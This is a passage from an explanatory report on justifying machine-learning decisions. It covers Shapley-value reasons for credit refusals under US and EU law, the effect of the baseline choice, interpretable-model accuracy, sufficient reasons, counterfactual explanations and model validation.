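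A manufacturer could therefore try to meet these expectations with clear instructions, performance figures for different patient groups and a list of known failures. If it also includes heat maps or SHAP values, a hospital should ask for the results of its usability tests on cases where the model was wrong, and compare how often clinicians followed the model's incorrect outputs with and without the explanation.

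## Using Shapley values to state why credit was refused

A US lender that refuses credit has to give reasons. Shapley values are an obvious way to find them, because they can divide the difference between a refused applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the entries on the application. Whether this produces a lawful and useful list depends on what counts as a reason and which approved applicant the lender picks for the comparison.

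### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Since amendments in 1976, it has also required a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can ask for them. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of it.

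A lender can't give applicants only a vague reason for refusing credit, such as that they fell short of the qualifying score or of its internal standards. It also can't tick the closest reason on a standard form if its model used a different factor.

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, and it must name the real factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant would find it odd. Shanklin and colleagues read these rules as a legal requirement that explanations be faithful.

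A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also doesn't have to give a particular number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason.

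The reasons must also come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If an application passes the model and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review, because SHAP values for the model would explain a decision in the applicant's favour.

The interpretation gives two example methods for choosing reasons. Both suit a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then names the factors with the largest shortfalls. The two methods can produce different reasons, as in these invented figures.

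| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 10 | 18 | 8 | 40 | 30 |
| Payment history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 20 |

The main reason is payment history under the first method and utilisation under the second. A lender may use either method, or any other whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

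This last rule is the best legal support for using Shapley values. In a scorecard, the points for one factor don't depend on the other factors, so Shapley values computed by comparing the applicant with each person who just passed, then averaging the results, equal the shortfalls of 8 and 15 exactly. The interpretation is much less helpful for a model with interactions. It dates from 1985, and its example methods assume that every factor has its own score.

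### The withdrawn circular and the 2026 rule

In a circular published in the Federal Register (2022), the CFPB told lenders that these duties apply however complicated their models are, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that lenders using post-hoc explanations, which approximate the model, "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", and warned that this might not be possible for less interpretable models.

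CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular among dozens of documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The circular created no legal duties, and the Act and Regulation B still require accurate reasons. Lenders no longer have an explicit instruction to validate post-hoc explanations, but a lender that can't check its reasons still can't know whether they are accurate.

Validation would also have to cover more than the arithmetic, because a lender could confirm that its software computes exact Shapley values and still send misleading reasons, as in the example of the applicant with the guarantor.

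In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Under this test, a neutral lending practice could be illegal if it harmed a protected group more than others and lacked a good enough business justification. The regulation now treats a neutral factor as discriminatory only if someone deliberately designed or applied it as a proxy for a protected group. SHAP is little help in establishing that intent, because it can show that a model relies on postcode but not why the lender included it.

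The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the provisions on adverse action notices remain unchanged. Opponents have sued over the rule in Washington, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. A court decision striking down the rule would therefore leave the notice provisions as they are.

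The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that the seemingly neutral rent and employment records lenders use can serve as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### The Wells Fargo procedure

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe how a lender could use Shapley values to identify its reasons for refusing credit. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. The application shows commercial interest, but it doesn't show that the bank relies on the procedure for its refusal letters.

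The procedure has four steps:

1. Group closely related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as several measures of late payment.
2. Choose an approved applicant, real or constructed, as the baseline.
3. Divide the difference between the two applicants' predicted risks among the factors, using Shapley values.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The third step uses the single-baseline version of SHAP and measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. With five factors, the lender needs to run the model on only 32 combinations of the two applicants' values. Nothing in this calculation is random, so repeating it gives the same ranking, without the changes between runs that Hwang and colleagues found when they drew new background data each time.

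Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated credit card data for 50,000 customers, with ten features. They trained a neural network to predict default and refused anyone with a predicted chance above 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted chance of 85.8%. The table shows each item's share of the difference from the approved baseline.

| Before grouping | Share | After grouping | Share |
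|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts at least 30 days past due | 31.3% | Late payments | 75.7% |
| Amount currently past due | 28.9% | Age of credit history | 30.2% |
| Age of credit history | 26.5% | Utilisation | −0.3% |
| Accounts at least 60 days past due | 16.6% | Balances | −5.5% |

Without grouping, three of the four reasons in this applicant's letter would describe the same problem. Grouping would reduce the list to two reasons. It also stops the software from running the model on impossible combinations, such as an amount past due with no overdue accounts.

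Grouping features for the calculation makes the stated reason less specific. An applicant who reads "late payments" won't know which of three records to check, so the lender might still name the worst one in the letter.

Nair and colleagues also constrained the network so that, for example, more late payments could never lower the predicted risk. They think every credit model should meet such conditions, because otherwise its reasons may make no sense to applicants. This is better than using a constraint to correct only the explanation, as He and colleagues did in their insulin trial, because it changes the model's decisions and the explanations change with them.

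### Which approved applicant to compare with

In their illustration, Nair and colleagues used a very safe baseline, built from favourable values of each feature. Another of their refused applicants shows how this baseline affects the explanation.

| | Predicted chance of default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 1.6% | −4.12 |
| Cut-off for approval | 25% | −1.10 |
| Refused applicant | 29.4% | −0.88 |

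The applicant missed the cut-off by only 0.22, but the procedure explains their whole gap of 3.24 from the baseline. About 93% of that gap lies on the approved side of the cut-off. The explanation is therefore mostly about why this person is not an excellent applicant rather than why the lender refused them.

The age of the credit history accounted for the largest share of the gap, at 59.4%, followed by credit inquiries, at 36.2%. The applicant's three inquiries in the past year alone accounted for 1.01 of the gap. The network's response to inquiries was nearly linear, so each one added roughly 0.34, and one fewer would probably have been enough for approval. The letter would mention inquiries, but it would first list the age of the credit history, which the applicant can improve only by waiting.

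Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the cut-off. A notice should explain why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, and the first example method in the official interpretation compares applicants with people who just passed. Such a baseline also tells applicants more about where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, and they discuss using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. They note that the position of the cut-off line is uncertain because the lender estimates it from data, and that having a different baseline for each applicant could be hard to explain to customers.

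Many baselines are possible even close to the cut-off. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters. (Agus Sudjianto was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers.) They simulated credit records, trained an ensemble of decision trees and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then explained each refusal twice, each time comparing the applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. The first 50 were drawn from everyone just inside the cut-off, and the second 50 were those whom the trees treated as most similar to the applicant.

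Switching from the first set to the second changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. The data were simulated, so Sudjianto and Burakov could also replace the trained model with the true formula for risk, which changed the main reason for only about 7%. The choice of comparison mattered much more than the model's errors.

One applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of their credit limit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

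| | Everyone who just passed | Similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an account at least 30 days past due | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card and other revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of the age of the credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |

This applicant stands out for late payments when compared with everyone who narrowly passed, but for how much credit they use when compared with people who had also paid late. Both sets of Shapley values correctly describe the same decision by the same model, and Sudjianto and Burakov leave the choice between them to the lender's policy. The lender should at least set that policy in advance, so that staff can't choose the comparison case by case to avoid reasons that would be awkward to put in writing.

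In the last row, the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of their history was the second-largest contribution against them in the first comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that a long history raised the risk for people with high utilisation. A lender could lawfully give "length of credit history" as a reason without saying whether the history was too short or too long. Most applicants would assume that theirs was too short, and this one would probably think the lender had made a mistake. A constraint like Nair and colleagues' would prevent such a case by stopping a longer history from raising the predicted risk.

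Sudjianto and Burakov also warn against confusing a reason for refusal with evidence about default. They measure evidence by how much a factor changes the odds of default once the lender knows everything else. Suppose 10% of people with the same other records default, and the applicant's card use raises this to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. But if a file contains two copies of the same late payment, neither copy adds any evidence once the lender knows the other. A lender that chose its reasons by evidence could therefore leave out a late payment that its model had counted heavily. The notice has to describe what the model scored, so this measure can't replace an attribution.

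### When two factors count only together

Shanklin and colleagues' four-factor applicant is a hard case for the Wells Fargo procedure. A short history and high utilisation together account for 4 of the applicant's 9.5 points of risk, but a letter that gives two reasons would list only delinquency and inquiries.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with more than 6 points. The table shows what would happen if one entry were wrong and the lender corrected it.

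| Corrected entry | New score | Decision | Named in the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 6.5 | Refused | Yes |
| Recent inquiries | 7 | Refused | Yes |
| Short credit history | 5.5 | Approved | No |
| High utilisation | 5.5 | Approved | No |

Correcting both entries the notice names would also lead to approval, so it has some use. But correcting either of the two entries it leaves out would be enough alone, and omitting them defeats the notice's purpose of helping people correct mistakes.

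There is still a reasonable case for the procedure. If every factor got credit for the full effect of correcting it, the four credits would total 13.5 points, although the applicant is only 9.5 points above the baseline, because the 4 points that history and utilisation add jointly would count twice. Splitting those points between the two avoids this, and it makes sense if a principal reason is a factor with a large share of the responsibility for the score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't settle the matter and that a lender has to justify its choice.

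The choice of baseline can also reverse the result. Everyone in the first column of the next table has 6 points or fewer, so the lender would approve them all.

| Approved applicant used as the baseline | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problems (0 points) | 2 | 2 | **3** | **2.5** |
| Short history and high utilisation (4 points) | 0 | 0 | **3** | **2.5** |
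| Delinquency and inquiries (5.5 points) | **2** | **2** | 0 | 0 |
| Short history, delinquency and inquiries (5.5 points) | 0 | **4** | 0 | 0 |

The bold figures mark the factors that a two-reason letter would name. The two baselines closest to the cut-off yield the reasons that the first letter omitted, and they leave out the delinquency entirely, even though it added 3 points. A lender that averaged over many people near the cut-off would get a result in between.

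Grouping also affects the result here. If the lender treated history and utilisation as one factor, that factor would get all 4 points against the first baseline and rank highest. However, Nair and colleagues group correlated features, and features that interact need not be correlated.

A simpler remedy is to give more reasons. In this example, a letter with four reasons would name every factor. In a model with more factors, the lender could also correct one entry at a time, rerun the model, and add any factor whose correction alone would reverse the refusal. There is a strong case for calling such a factor a principal reason, whatever its Shapley value.

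*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct errors. An applicant could then find a wrong utilisation figure even if the refusal letter never mentioned utilisation. The full list doesn't show which entry mattered, though, so applicants still need the stated reasons. The state's new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

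### Tests of commercial tools

Several companies sell software that produces reasons for refusals. FinRegLab, a research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess to test commercial and open-source tools. Their 2023 report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, is more encouraging than much of the research on SHAP. Some tools reliably identified features related to a model's refusals, for complex models as well as simple ones. But the tools differed in quality, none was best at every task, and the results depended on how people used them.

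These results don't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that SHAP did little better than guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output. A tool can correctly identify late payments as important to a refusal without showing what a small change in any one feature would do. Identifying the important factors is enough for a notice, since the law doesn't require the lender to say how a factor mattered, but an applicant who treats the notice as advice needs to know what changing a factor would do.

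The favourable findings are about particular tools and models. They are good reason to reject the claim that no post-hoc method can find the reasons for a refusal, but they don't show that a different vendor's product works on a lender's own model.

### Explaining a credit score in Europe

European law requires more explanation than US law in one respect. The leading case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its assessment. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions, and an Austrian court found that the firm hadn't provided it.

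The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the firm used and how, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Giving the person the algorithm or a description of every step in the calculation doesn't achieve this. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result.

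A bare list of four factors might satisfy Regulation B but probably not this standard, because it doesn't show how the firm used the data. Shapley values come closer, since they show the direction and size of each factor's contribution, but they mean little to a customer who doesn't know what the comparison is. "Your utilisation added 2 points" is incomplete unless the firm also says "compared with an applicant who had none of these problems". The court's suggestion about different data requires another kind of statement, which the firm can get only by changing the data and running the model again.

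Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system seriously affects them. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the Act's high-risk list. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 86 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal left Article 86's date unchanged, but it would also postpone the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, and the right depends on those.

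### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors also care about explanations, because a bank that doesn't understand its credit model may misjudge its losses. In their paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that explanations from current methods can be inaccurate or unstable, and may not generalise from one case to others. There is also no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete.

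They suggest that supervisors weigh explainability against performance and allow complex models that are hard to explain where they perform better and the bank has adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest tighter limits, such as restricting complex AI to certain kinds of exposure. This approach is sensible for a bank's own risks, but it works badly for refusal letters, because an applicant who is given the wrong reasons doesn't benefit when a more accurate model reduces the bank's losses.

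On 17 April 2026, three US federal agencies relaxed their expectations of banks by replacing the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. It therefore applies to a neural network or tree ensemble that scores loan applications. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on how examiners should review credit scoring models.

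The new guidance isn't binding. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Examiners still review these models, and PYMNTS reported in November that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another of the agencies, was giving examiners a framework for reviewing AI. A bank that ignored the guidance would still have to send accurate reasons under Regulation B, as would lenders that are too small for the guidance or aren't banks.

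## Other ways to justify a model's decision

A lender or hospital can justify a model's decision without attributions. It can use a model simple enough to read, prove which facts were enough for the decision, state what change would have reversed it, or show that the model works well overall. These options support different claims, and none suits every case.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

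In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument against post-hoc explanations. An explanation that perfectly matched a complicated model would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original model. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and a reader can't tell which. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models, whose calculations serve as the explanation.

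One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could check these rules by hand. COMPAS's many inputs also make data entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

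Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations meant to imitate a whole model. A statement about a single decision, such as a sufficient reason or a counterfactual, can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the model.

### What an interpretable model costs in accuracy

Rudin rejects as a myth the usual objection that simpler models must predict less well, at least for tables of meaningful features. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, repeats the claim that interpretable models don't generally lose accuracy.

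Much of the recent evidence concerns additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the values. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves by fitting small decision trees to one feature at a time (*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, 2025). Some versions also include terms for pairs of features.

The table compares interpretable models with black boxes, which are models too complicated for a person to follow. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a borrower who defaults, above a randomly chosen negative one.

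| Prediction | Measure | Interpretable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default in Taiwan | AUC | Scorecard, 0.719 | Boosted trees, 0.775 |
| Diabetes | AUC | EBM, 0.829 | Boosted trees, 0.823 |
| Perinatal mental health | AUC | EBM, 0.821 | Random forest, 0.795 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | Share of variation explained | Ten rules, 0.31 | 1,000 boosted trees, 0.32 |

The credit figures come from *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026), and the diabetes figures come from *BAM* (Koike, 2026). *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights* reports the third comparison. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) condensed the trees in the last column into the ten rules.

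Only the scorecard lost much accuracy, and it is the least flexible of the four interpretable models. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites tests from 2023 in which an EBM did about as well as boosted trees on credit data. The diabetes result may slightly overstate how well the EBM compares with boosted trees, because Koike left the boosted trees at their default settings.

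Additive models do badly when combinations of features matter. On bike rental data, Koike's explainable boosting machine (EBM) had an average error of 100 without terms for pairs of features and 49 with them, compared with 41 for boosted trees.

A much larger comparison is less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a regularly updated benchmark for predictions from tables, and *TabAbax* (2026) reports the benchmark's October 2026 results on 51 datasets. Methods are scored with Elo ratings, as in chess. The EBM scored 1,220 and the boosted-tree method XGBoost scored 1,336, which implies that the EBM would do better on about a third of datasets. The top score, 1,957, went to a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance to make predictions from new tables. That gap implies that the EBM would do better than this model on only one or two datasets in a hundred.

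The objection about accuracy is therefore stronger than when Rudin wrote. It also applies to boosted trees, which lost to the best foundation models almost as often. But results averaged over many fields don't show how large the gap is for a particular lender or hospital. Rudin proposed requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would at least show how much accuracy the organisation gains from the complexity. The organisation would have to try several interpretable methods, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found no stable ranking among them on 79 classification datasets.

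SHAP can become a reason to choose a black box over a simpler model. In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease*, a simple linear model, which would not have needed SHAP, performed comparably to XGBoost. The researchers chose XGBoost partly because it handles interactions and missing values and partly because SHAP could explain its predictions.

A lender could also combine the two approaches, as Kanziga and colleagues did by training boosted trees to correct a scorecard's errors. The combined model was as accurate as boosted trees alone on the Taiwanese data, but the scorecard supplied at least 90% of the result for only about 6% of people. In East African data on who has a bank account, rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a result that depended heavily on the correction. Part of this gap probably comes from the measure, which tends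 to rate a result as less interpretable when the scorecard's predicted probability is low. Still, a lender using such a model should check whether some groups get worse explanations than others.

### Checking SHAP against an additive model

An additive model has the form

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where b is a constant and each fᵢ is the curve for one feature. For such a model, the value function of marginal SHAP is

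v(S) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) over the known features + Σ E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)] over the unknown ones

When feature i becomes known, only its own term changes, from its average to its actual value. The change is the same whichever features are already known, so averaging over orders makes no difference:

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)]

Suppose an applicant's utilisation adds 1.2 to the log-odds of default, and its average contribution across the background data is 0.5. The SHAP value must then be 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and anyone who has the curve can check it.

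Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove this result in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, even for features that are related. They also ran the standard KernelSHAP software on an additive model, and its values fell almost exactly on the model's curve. For conditional SHAP, the result holds only if the features are independent. SHAP values must also be calculated on the scale on which the model's terms add up, which for a yes-or-no prediction is usually log-odds, not probability.

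If an additive model includes pair terms, its SHAP values no longer match its single-feature curves. In the four-factor credit example, such a model could list "short history and high utilisation together: 4 points" as one entry. SHAP would divide those points between the two factors, which hides that they count only together.

The check is a good way to test SHAP software, but a lender with an additive model hardly needs SHAP. The model's curves also show how the prediction would change if a single entry changed, which SHAP values don't.

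### Interpretable models that are hard to interpret

An additive model can be exact and still hard to understand. Koike argues that the curves and pair terms EBMs learn are often so irregular that an expert can't compare them with existing knowledge. His alternative uses only smooth hills and valleys, each defined on a pair of features. With 15 of these, it was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms.

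Smoothing can also remove real effects. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses explainable boosting machines to study patient risk because their trees can detect sudden jumps that smoother models miss. Such a jump could occur because doctors start treatment at a particular threshold. A hospital can inspect and edit the curve, but someone has to decide whether each jump reflects patients' biology, their treatment or noise.

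Rudin suggests that some interpretable image models can match the accuracy of black boxes. One prominent type, the prototype network, compares parts of an image, such as an X-ray, with stored examples from its training images and adds up the similarity scores. It might explain a diagnosis of pneumonia by showing a patch of the patient's lung beside a similar patch from an earlier patient who had the disease.

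The sum is exact, but the pictures may not be faithful. The network measures similarity using its own internal features, so two patches might match because of brightness or image noise when a doctor assumes they match because of the shadow. The highlighted patch can also mislead about location, because each internal position in a deep network usually draws on a larger area of the image than the patch shown. A hospital should therefore test a prototype network's pictures as it would a saliency map.

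### Proving which facts were enough

Huang and Marques-Silva used minimal sufficient sets to criticise SHAP. A lender could also give an applicant one of these sets as a sufficient reason for its decision, because the facts in the set guarantee that decision whatever the other facts are.

Take the four-factor applicant again, with a risk score of 9.5 and a lender that refuses anyone above 6 points. To find a sufficient reason, the software starts with all four facts fixed and tries to release them one at a time:

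1. Release the recent inquiries. Without them the score would be 7, still a refusal, so they aren't needed.
2. Release the delinquency as well. The score could fall to 4, so this fact has to stay.
3. Release utilisation instead. The score could fall to 3, so it stays.
4. Release the short history instead. The score could again fall to 3, so it stays.

The short history, high utilisation and delinquency were therefore enough for the refusal. Starting with the delinquency would have produced a different reason, with the inquiries replacing the delinquency. Both reasons include the short history and high utilisation, which a two-reason letter based on Shapley values would omit.

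This is a proof about the model rather than an estimate. Marques-Silva contrasts it with Anchors, a popular tool that searches for similar sets by sampling, and reports that in the vast majority of cases such tools return sets that aren't sufficient.

The software needs only one check per feature, but each check can take a lot of computation because it has to cover every possible value of the released features. For an additive model without pair terms, the software adds the lowest possible value of each released term. For a single decision tree, it looks for a leaf that gives a different decision and that the fixed facts don't rule out. Both methods are fast enough for any such model a lender is likely to use.

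Exact checks are much harder for large ensembles and neural networks. An ensemble of 500 trees with eight leaves each has up to 8⁵⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Automated reasoning software can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the time it needs depends on the model. In 2023, Marques-Silva called scaling to complex models the best-known limitation of formal explanations. Checking only a sample of inputs, as nuSHAP does, is faster but gives up the guarantee. A lender with an ensemble would have to find out whether exact checks finish in a reasonable time on its model. An X-ray classifier is a far larger problem, since even a small 224 × 224 pixel image has 50,176 features.

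Even a decision tree can give needlessly long reasons, which makes them harder to read. Suppose a tree for the guarantor example tests for savings and then for a guarantor. The branch for an applicant who has both includes both, although the guarantor alone determines the score. A sufficient reason would leave out the savings. But a sufficient reason can be long too, partly because it must hold even for combinations of values that no real person has.

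Sufficient reasons suit an applicant or regulator who wants to know whether the stated facts were enough to determine the decision. They don't show how much each fact mattered or whether the lender's rule is fair.

### Saying what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual statement describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision, such as "we would have approved you if you had owed $1,000 less". If the lender reruns the model with only the debt reduced by that amount and the model approves the application, the statement is true of that model, however complicated it is.

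Many such statements can be true at once. The applicant in the four-factor example would have been approved with a longer credit history, with lower utilisation, or with neither the delinquency nor the inquiries. When features can take many values, as income and debt can, countless combinations may fall just across the cut-off.

The lender has to choose which of these changes to report. Rudin objects that the minimal change can differ from person to person, so the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for the applicant. One applicant could easily pay off $1,000, while another would find it easier to work more hours, and the lender's database may not show which. A lender could also report a harmless-looking statement and leave out an equally true but embarrassing one, such as "if you had been ten years younger". Reporting several different changes reduces this problem but doesn't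 remove it.

Even if a counterfactual is true, an applicant who acts on it may still be rejected. Paying off a card and closing it might shorten the applicant's credit history, and the lender might have replaced the model before the applicant tries again. For X-rays, testing a counterfactual requires a realistic image without the shadow. If the edited image looks unnatural, the diagnosis may change because of the editing rather than the missing shadow.

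Counterfactual statements are the best answer to an applicant who asks what to change, as long as the lender chooses changes the applicant could make. They are less suitable as a complete list of what counted against the applicant.

### Validating the model instead of explaining each case

Some researchers think hospitals should stop asking for explanations of individual outputs. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods are unlikely to give doctors or patients what they want from such explanations. A heat map can show that part of the lung mattered without showing what the classifier found there. Rudin makes the same point with a photograph of a dog whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical.

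Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including tests on patients from other hospitals. They compare AI with drugs such as paracetamol, which doctors prescribe although scientists only partly understand how it works. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults and auditors examine a system, but caution against requiring them for clinical use.

Validation is a strong justification for a diagnostic classifier, because a patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right and validation measures this directly. Jabbour and colleagues' trial also suggests that heat maps do little to protect patients from a biased model. However, validation can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital where the model was tested.

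Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which suggests human oversight and other safeguards where an insurer can't explain a complex system well enough. Where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations, insurers could use a simpler model. They could also use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models, so that staff can still follow the calculation that sets the customer's price.

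A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether its decision about a particular person is right. A classifier that is right for 95% of 1,000 patients is still wrong for 50 of them. The problem is more serious in lending because lenders usually can't fully check their refusals, since they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. If a lender refused someone because of a wrong credit utilisation figure, the model's accuracy on thousands of other people would neither reveal the mistake nor give that applicant the reasons the law requires.
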